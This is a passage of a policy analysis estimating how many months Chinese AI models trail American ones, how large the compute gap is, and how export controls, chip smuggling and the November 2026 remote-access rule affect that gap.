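Nearly all of the gap comes from the top three rows. CAISI weights five domains equally, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in this list, so two tests supply two-fifths of V4 Pro's score. With other weights, the lag could easily have been six months, or ten. But the maths competitions can't show much of a gap, because both models get almost everything right. The three tests with large gaps leave more room for a difference, because GPT-5.5 still fails more than a fifth of the tasks on each.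 GPT-5.5 also fails more than a fifth of the tasks on FrontierScience, yet V4 Pro is only five points behind there, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the large gaps.

Some of CAISI's scores are lower than other testers' scores. Readers of *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the official ARC-AGI-2 results were about 69 percent for Opus 4.6 and 85 percent for GPT-5.5, against CAISI's 63 and 79. CAISI says it averages the scores differently. Since it marked American and Chinese models the same way, this shouldn't affect its estimate of the lag much.

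Critics could also object that CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export controls, and so might want to find China well behind. But CAISI took some care to be fair. It ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

Independent results for V4 Pro lie between the two figures. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found it comparable on short cybersecurity tasks to a model released five months earlier. On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it was only 2.2 months behind, according to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

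### Public tests and private ones

The LessWrong analysis is the best attempt to measure how much the choice of tests matters. It uses nine public and eight private benchmarks. It divides each one into score levels, usually 5 percent apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached 4.3 months later, in January 2025. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

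This is probably because developers of open-weight models train on material that resembles the public tests, or adjust their models until the scores rise. American companies do this too, but perhaps less, since they have more paying customers to learn from. The analysts suspect that the lag in everyday work is even longer, though they call this speculation.

Private tests are also biased, and can make the gap look larger than it is. To keep their tasks secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the score without anyone noticing. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, which could make American models look better than they are. The true gap is probably somewhat less than eight to ten months.

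### Percentages and months

Several widely quoted figures give the capability gap as a percentage of a score. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent on a public leaderboard in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June as 6 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in China Daily, reports a record low of about 3 percent by October, though the Chinese state owns that newspaper.

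A small percentage difference in ECI scores can correspond to a long lag. GPT-5 scores 150, about 5 percent below GPT-5.5's 158, yet OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same difference would be 14 percent.

On tests with a maximum score, the gap also tends to shrink as both sides approach full marks. The fall that Bloomberg Intelligence reports may be partly real, but converting it into a lag in months would require knowing how old the American models at the same level were.

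### Does "open-weight" mean Chinese?

Many recent measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind on average, or 8 ECI points. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the same data would give a lag of six months.

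For the past two years the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag have been similar. The LessWrong analysts repeated their work with only Chinese open-weight models and got nearly the same results for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese lag was clearly longer, because the best open models were American. This helps to explain why Epoch AI found an average open-weight lag of only three months for January 2023 to October 2025, but an average Chinese lag of seven months for nearly the same years.

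Chinese companies also have closed models, but these have not been much better than their open-weight ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored about the same on the ECI as the open-weight model Alibaba released in July.

By the end of April 2026, the three best open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index came from Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52, against 60 for GPT-5.5, the best closed model. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore now, in effect, a measure of how far Chinese open-weight models are behind.

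### Harder tasks, longer lags

An average over many skills can hide large differences between them. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025, scored 93 percent on a maths competition, while GPT-5 scored 92 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi solved 40 percent and GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. Chinese models tend to do worst when they have to work through a long series of steps on their own.

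Cybersecurity is the best-studied case. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as American models from four months earlier. On the networks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed somewhat. UK AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the Chinese models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each one.

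In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. That is longer than UK AISI's range for the short tasks, but the two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the lag grew over the summer. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months outside cybersecurity, on a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

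The British and American institutes jointly tested one model, Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. A week later, the institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one benchmark, each model was given 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and had to turn them into attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

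In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. They tested the American models without the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks, so the results reflect what those models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them.

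### Kimi K3 and the models nobody can test

Moonshot's own results suggested that K3 had caught up with US models, but they covered only some skills. Across the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of these three models had been out for seven weeks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work with software tools, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics.

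The same author measured K3's lag on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems, K3 was about a month and a half behind. On the ECI, where the author estimated its score at 155.5 from early results, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The ECI figure is more useful because that index adjusts for how hard each test is. But the estimate came from only a few benchmarks, and the score could plausibly be anything from 154 to 158.

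All these lags are measured between public releases. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, and the delay can differ between the two countries. If American companies hold a finished model for three months on average and Chinese companies for one, the lag in finishing models is two months longer than the lag in releasing them.

Mythos Preview shows how long the delay before public release can be. Anthropic's employees had a version of it from 24 February 2026 and selected partners had it from 7 April, but the public didn't get a model of similar ability, Fable 5, until early June. A Chinese company that matched Fable 5 in early December would be six months behind the public release but more than nine months behind Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview. Scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America adds about a month to the usual lag, which seems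 low given these dates.

A hidden model doesn't always lengthen the lag, though. K3's lag depends on when American models passed its level, which they did in February or March 2026 with models that anyone could use. Mythos Preview was well above that level, so counting it widens the capability gap but doesn't change K3's lag. Mythos Preview matters more for estimating how long China will take to reach today's frontier. Extending the ECI trend, scaling01 expects Chinese models to match it in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release and about twice K3's measured lag. The two lags would be equal if both sides improved at the same steady rate, but Mythos Preview was a large jump.

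Neither figure predicts what would happen if American companies slowed down, for instance to allow more time for safety work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the outcome would depend on how much of China's progress comes from American models and chips.

China could have hidden models too. A laboratory working for the army would have no reason to publish benchmark scores, so these measurements would miss its models. The companies that outsiders can observe have reasons to release their best work quickly, since good results bring them users and investors. But the public record is mostly evidence about released models, so it can't rule out a shorter lag, or even a Chinese lead in something secret.

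### The trend since 2023

The lag was longest at the beginning, reaching 14 months on the ECI in 2024, and has been well below that since. The trend since early 2025 is less clear because it depends on the starting point and the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the open-weight lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. The LessWrong analysts found that the lag was smallest with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks.

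DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart. V3 was an ordinary language model that matched an American one from early 2024. R1 was one of the first models anywhere to reason at length before answering, and it followed OpenAI's o1-preview within months. A trend line for the lag will probably slope down if it starts from V3 and up if it starts from R1, so neither is a good basis for a forecast.

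In mid-2026 Doubleword's half-joking *Prediction* (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. But by yaroslavvb's count, the lag on that index was 2.2 months with V4 Pro in April and 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June, so it was not shrinking steadily even then. Scaling01's projections depend heavily on the index used. Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never do on the ECI.

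Most estimates since early 2025 put the lag at four to ten months, excluding the indices that rely most on public coding tests. UK AISI's results and K3's ECI score suggest that it narrowed somewhat in 2026, while the private benchmarks suggest that it widened. Overall, the lag seems to have shrunk from more than a year to about six months by early 2025 and stayed roughly steady since, with an uncertainty of two or three months either way. That margin could easily hide a slow rise or fall.

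No Chinese model has ranked first in published results on the ECI, in CAISI's overall scores or on the Artificial Analysis index. K3 came closest. According to the newsletter Interconnects, it ranked second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and third on Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Chinese models have led on narrower measures. K3 came first in a ranking of models that build web pages, and shared the lead with Fable 5 in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model plans and carries out programming work by itself. The last two skills are important for AI research, so those results matter more than the lead in web design. Together, the results show that Chinese developers can build the best released model for a particular job,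 but not that a Chinese model was the first to do something no American model could do, which would break the rule that a follower never leads.

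## How large is the compute gap, and how long can controls keep it open?

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, but the size of the gap depends on whether one compares chip production or the compute developers have. Nvidia will make about 25 times as much AI compute as Huawei in 2026, yet American developers as a group have only six to nine times as much as Chinese developers. The second gap is smaller mainly because Chinese developers also use American chips, which they import, smuggle or rent abroad.

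### Chips made, installed and rented

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's rated speed by that of the H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates.

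*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, also projects 4 percent for 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027. Its author, McGuire, works at the Council on Foreign Relations and supports the controls. These figures come from a case he made generous to Huawei, which assumes it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his central case, the share is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. The generous case was more realistic than he thought. It assumed Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates he knew of, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many. For 2026, Epoch AI's count is halfway between his two cases.

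Neither Nvidia's output nor Huawei's equals its country's supply of AI chips. Nvidia sells to much of the world, and Google designs its own AI chips with Broadcom's help. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China has other chip designers, such as Cambricon, but Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the country's output.

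National estimates are meant to count all the compute that developers can use. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It finds a ratio of about six to one before any tightening of the controls.

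Rented chips make up a large part of the Chinese total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese remote access to foreign data centres at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is more than Huawei will make this year. The same report forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out before the United States restricted such rentals in November.

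| What the ratio compares | US to China |
|---|---|
| Compute made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei (Epoch AI) | 25 |
| Compute available to each country's developers (Parrack) | 9 |
| The same (Wang) | 7 |
| Compute installed in the US and available to Chinese firms (Rhodium Group) | 6 |

Spending shows a similar gap. McGuire reports that in late 2025 American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies can't get the chips to fill more data centres.

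### The view from above Horinger

CSIS warned that China could have far fewer chips nationally and still gather enough of them in one place. One of the largest known sites is a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026) studied for Epoch AI using satellite photographs in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

Nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat, so they measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They left out one zone whose buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They identified which buildings were running by looking for water vapour over the towers, or for coloured ghost images that moving fan blades had left in the photographs. To work out which chips each building probably held, they used estimates of what Huawei was selling four months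 before the building opened.

Cottier and Bye found about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B at the Horinger site in China. Together these provide 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye looked for bigger Chinese sites and found only two that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

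By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910Bs. Even on a single site, they would have provided roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, less than the 1.1 million or so at Colossus 2. But Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them, and they have rented many abroad, so the largest cluster that a Chinese laboratory can use may be in another country.

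### Why Huawei can't simply make more

Huawei needs both faster chips and more of them. The Ascend 950, its best chip of 2026, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. At likely prices, it provides less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300. It provides about as much memory bandwidth per dollar, though, and bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a model is answering questions.

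Lithography machines set the limit on speed. They print a chip's transistors onto silicon with light, and the finer the print, the more transistors fit. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all the advanced machines, and China can't buy them. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fits 224 million on Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last through 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced machines before then. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser.

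The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. This memory is made of stacks of thin chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms bought about 13 million foreign stacks in the months before the United States restricted their sale to China in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, mainly CXMT.

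CXMT was putting 5,000 silicon wafers a month into high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 100,000 in 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte will rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to about nine times, mostly because of Nvidia's faster chips. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

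To use less of this memory, Huawei will put a slower, more common kind in about half the chips it makes in 2026. Those chips will be suited to processing a user's prompt but less suited to generating the answer. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, an amount Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

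Yield is the share of finished chips that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, a larger chip is more likely to contain one:

```
yield = e^(-D × A)
```

Here *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the chip's area. In an example from Epoch AI, a factory that gets a 70 percent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would get only 12 percent on an AI chip of 800. Huawei built the 910C from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 from two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, using the smaller pieces would raise the yield of each from about 18 percent to 35 percent, but leave less room for transistors.

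*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that SMIC's yields were below 50 percent in 2025, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same class of process. Low yields also affect what SMIC chooses to make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* explains that SMIC gave relatively little of its capacity to AI chips because small phone processors were better business. Factories usually improve with practice, so SMIC's yields should rise. But Huawei plans to get most of its next fourfold gain in speed from larger pieces of silicon or more of them in each package, and both make it more likely that a defect will ruin a chip.

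Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in networking. A large training run spreads its calculations over tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from other chips. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that any of them can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei already connects 384, and it plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later. At those sizes it can't connect every pair of chips at full speed, so its programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works. Still, the networking bottleneck is easing, and the remaining difficulty is mostly software. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

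### How American chips reach Chinese developers

Huawei's production has depended on leaks in the export controls. In 2024 it got about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another Chinese firm, Sophgo. Analysts who took apart a 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. So the output figures for 2025, and to some extent 2026, overstate what China can make by itself.

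Smugglers have also brought in finished Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, about nine times the power of the chips running at Horinger. These chips would equal about 700,000 H100s even if they were only as efficient as Huawei's, and they are more efficient than that. Smuggling has therefore probably given China about as much compute as Huawei makes in a year.

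The best-known case is Megaspeed. A headline that appeared alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* put Nvidia sales to China linked to Megaspeed at more than $7 billion. At about $40,000 a chip, that would buy 175,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly 440,000 H100-equivalents.

Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department also held off for months on putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026. On the same day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, citing input from "senior levels of the United States government". *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead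 even with chip controls* (2026) reports that he told Congress in early December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. If the reports about the investigation are right, the leak lasted partly because officials who knew about it didn't act.

Licensed sales could supply more compute than either smuggling or Huawei. To show what the policy might allow, McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures these chips would provide more than three times as much compute as Huawei's output for the year, but only about 13 percent as much as Nvidia's. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would give each company 750,000 chips, about two-thirds of what Colossus 2 has now.

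Chinese companies could rent chips abroad without smugglers or licences. The old rules controlled where a chip went, so a Chinese laboratory could legally train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia as long as somebody else owned them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, American officials were still working out how common it was.

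### What the remote-access rule changes

The November 2026 rule covers how a chip is used as well as where it goes. The need for a licence depends on whether a data centre gives Chinese companies "significant" compute. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

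Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. To keep supplying a million H100-equivalents with each data centre below the limit, foreign owners would need more than 1,300 separate data centres. The rule counts data centres as one if they share work over a network, so owners couldn't easily get below the limit by splitting up existing sites.

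The rule also applies when a data centre owner takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Owners who were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose future access to American chips.

The rule also addresses purchases like the one through Sophgo. Foundries outside China already had to presume that an order for an advanced processor was for an AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule leaves them fewer ways to show this when the customer isn't an approved designer.

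The rule's effect depends on how well the government enforces it and how freely it grants licences. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows the customer is Chinese, and customers can use shell companies to hide that. The rule could end most Chinese rental of American chips, or it could let the rentals continue with Washington deciding which to allow.

### Rhodium's two futures

Those are roughly the two paths that Rhodium Group models. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress stop smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Under the transactional approach, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American compute, but only through the largest American cloud companies. Rhodium splits each path by how well China expands its own chip production. The table gives American compute as a multiple of what Chinese firms can use.

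| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |
| Transactional approach | 7× | 5× | 3× |

Strict enforcement widens the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold, mainly because China loses access to foreign chips faster than it can replace them. By 2030, Chinese production matters as much as American policy. The gap that year is 17-fold if enforcement is strict and Chinese production is weak, and either strong production or a switch to the transactional approach alone cuts it to fivefold.

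The lag grows only with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so these ratios make the effect on the lag look larger than it is. At the growth rates used earlier, doubling the ratio would put Chinese developers about three months further behind.

Epoch AI's figures make strong Chinese production look less likely than weak production. In its optimistic case, China's capacity for high-bandwidth memory is about 18 times as large at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if Nvidia stopped growing in 2028, it would still make about seven times as much as Huawei. Rhodium's fivefold gap isn't directly comparable, because it covers whole countries and includes chips made in earlier years. But those older chips would mostly add to the American side, so it would be hard for China to narrow the gap to fivefold without foreign chips.

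Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is more likely than either one, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and technology executives go in and out of favour at the White House. Huang's return also suggests a muddle. In that case, the United States might lose the revenue from selling chips openly while China still got them through smugglers and lenient licences.

### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

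The usual objection to strict enforcement is that it will lead China to develop strong chip production of its own. According to ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that if the important advances in AI take ten years or more, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls will mainly have cost Nvidia revenue and sped up China's efforts. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to win in the long run because of the restrictions, unless AI achieves something decisive soon.

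Suppose this objection is entirely right, so that strict enforcement guarantees strong Chinese production and the transactional approach guarantees weak production. In Rhodium's scenarios, the gap in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy. If policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the larger gap whether production is strong or weak. So the objection has to be entirely right just for the two policies to tie in 2030, although strict enforcement would then leave China with the stronger industry, and China might narrow the gap afterwards.

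Chinese production of AI chips has grown under the controls. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia had 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 percent. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei presented a faster schedule for its new chips in September 2026. Beijing wanted its own industry long before 2022, so some of this growth would have happened anyway, but losing Nvidia's best chips very likely gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei.

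Selling H200s to China would take few orders from Huawei, which already can't make enough chips to meet demand. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company put off selling AI chips abroad in September 2026 because Chinese demand exceeded its supply. H200 sales might still discourage investment in factories that would make chips in later years, which is the more plausible form of Huang's argument.

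The objection also treats the controls as a single policy. Restrictions on selling Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, but restrictions on lithography machines, memory and foreign foundries reduce what Huawei can supply. These supply restrictions have done clear damage. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren announced the BR100, which may briefly have been the fastest AI chip in the world. Biren depended on TSMC to make it, but the controls stopped TSMC, and the chip never reached mass production. The United States could sell China more chips and still restrict the machines, so an argument for selling chips isn't a reason to lift the restrictions on machines.

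The objection is stronger for software. Programmers improve Nvidia's software by using it, and Chinese programmers who can't get Nvidia chips will do the same for Huawei's. There are signs that this has begun. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Ascend chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim Ryan Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's. But Huawei can improve its software without lithography machines, and once Chinese companies have rewritten their programs for its chips, lifting the controls won't necessarily bring them back to Nvidia.

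### How long is "permanently"?

The forecasts support a large gap until about 2030 but provide little evidence about later years. Huawei's main hope for the next decade is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of transistors on another so that more fit in the same area. By 2031, Huawei aims to match the transistor density of TSMC's most advanced planned process without advanced lithography. Huawei says its first phone chip to use the technique, from 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. It plans to use LogicFolding in AI chips from 2030.

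Stacking lowers yield further, because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about one in a hundred full-size two-layer AI chips would. Nvidia also expects to stack chips in 2028, using much denser layers. However, the export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. The United States could still restrict these machines, but it would have to act before China had bought enough of them. It acted too late with memory in 2024, and it left overseas rental unrestricted for four years.

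China can close the gap without matching Nvidia's chips if its total compute grows faster than America's for long enough. In Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese-made memory, the production gap halves between 2026 and 2028. If the national gap also halved every two years after 2030, Rhodium's 17-fold gap would disappear around 2038, and its fivefold gap around 2034 or 2035. Nobody can forecast chipmaking that far ahead, and the gap might stop narrowing or start to widen again. But these timelines are close to the ten years or more Thompson had in mind, so controls that are useful for the next few years may have little of the US lead left to protect by the end of the 2030s.

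## How much of the lag do the controls explain?

Chinese models would probably trail American ones today even if the United States had never restricted a chip. To know what the controls have added, one would have to know how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could buy every chip they could afford. Nobody has observed that, but the lag formula shows which quantity matters. Since the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, the other causes drop out:

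```
months added = 12 × ln k / ln G
```

Here *k* is the factor by which the controls have raised the compute ratio, and *G* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year, about 15. If the controls have doubled the ratio, they have added about three months to the lag. If they have raised it fivefold, they have added about seven months.

The difficulty is estimating *k*. When Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, it sells it to someone else, usually an American buyer, as Gregory Allen stresses in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (early 2025). Nvidia has had more buyers than chips since 2022, so Chinese purchases would have come largely out of American supply.

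According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), one research group puts about 70 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States and 10 percent in China, a ratio of seven. If Chinese companies would have bought 15 of those 70 percentage points without the controls, the split would be 55 to 25, a ratio of 2.2, and the controls would have added about five months to China's lag. If they would have bought only five points, the controls would have added two months.

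Comparing the lag before and after the controls doesn't help either. The United States imposed them in October 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year. The race to build large language models has taken place almost entirely under export controls, so there is no earlier lag to compare with.

### What Chinese executives say

The best-known testimony comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* explains that his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything and that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, so he had little reason to make excuses to investors. He may have wanted the controls lifted, but saying that they work gives Americans a reason to keep them.

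Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen attributes this to using Nvidia's H800, which has slower links, instead of the H100. That estimate seems too high for the chip alone, because Allen's paper also cites reports that the H800 was close enough to the H100 that almost nobody bothered to smuggle H100s while the H800 was on sale. Some of the difference probably came from methods, which would point to inexperience rather than export controls.

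eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at a Beijing summit in January 2026 that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which left little for research. Lin knew Alibaba's situation from the inside, but his research team competed for chips with Alibaba's paying customers, and part of his complaint was about how Chinese companies divide the chips they have.

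At the same summit, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), said the gap between the two countries might be widening. He gave the reason that American companies have many unreleased models, though people often quote him as evidence about chips. Zhipu had co-hosted the event and had just listed on the stock market, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The head of a newly listed company would normally want to sound more optimistic, which makes Tang's view of the gap more credible but tells us little about its cause.

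Tencent provided better evidence in November 2026. Two days after the Commerce Department released its rule on rented compute, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying that everyone in China now had less advanced compute. The rule was probably not just an excuse for a late product, though Lau might have welcomed one. He gave shareholders bad news about a specific model and a specific cause, and Tencent did not blame the rule for more than that. His colleague James Mitchell said on the same call that the cloud business would not suffer, because Chinese chips could handle inference.

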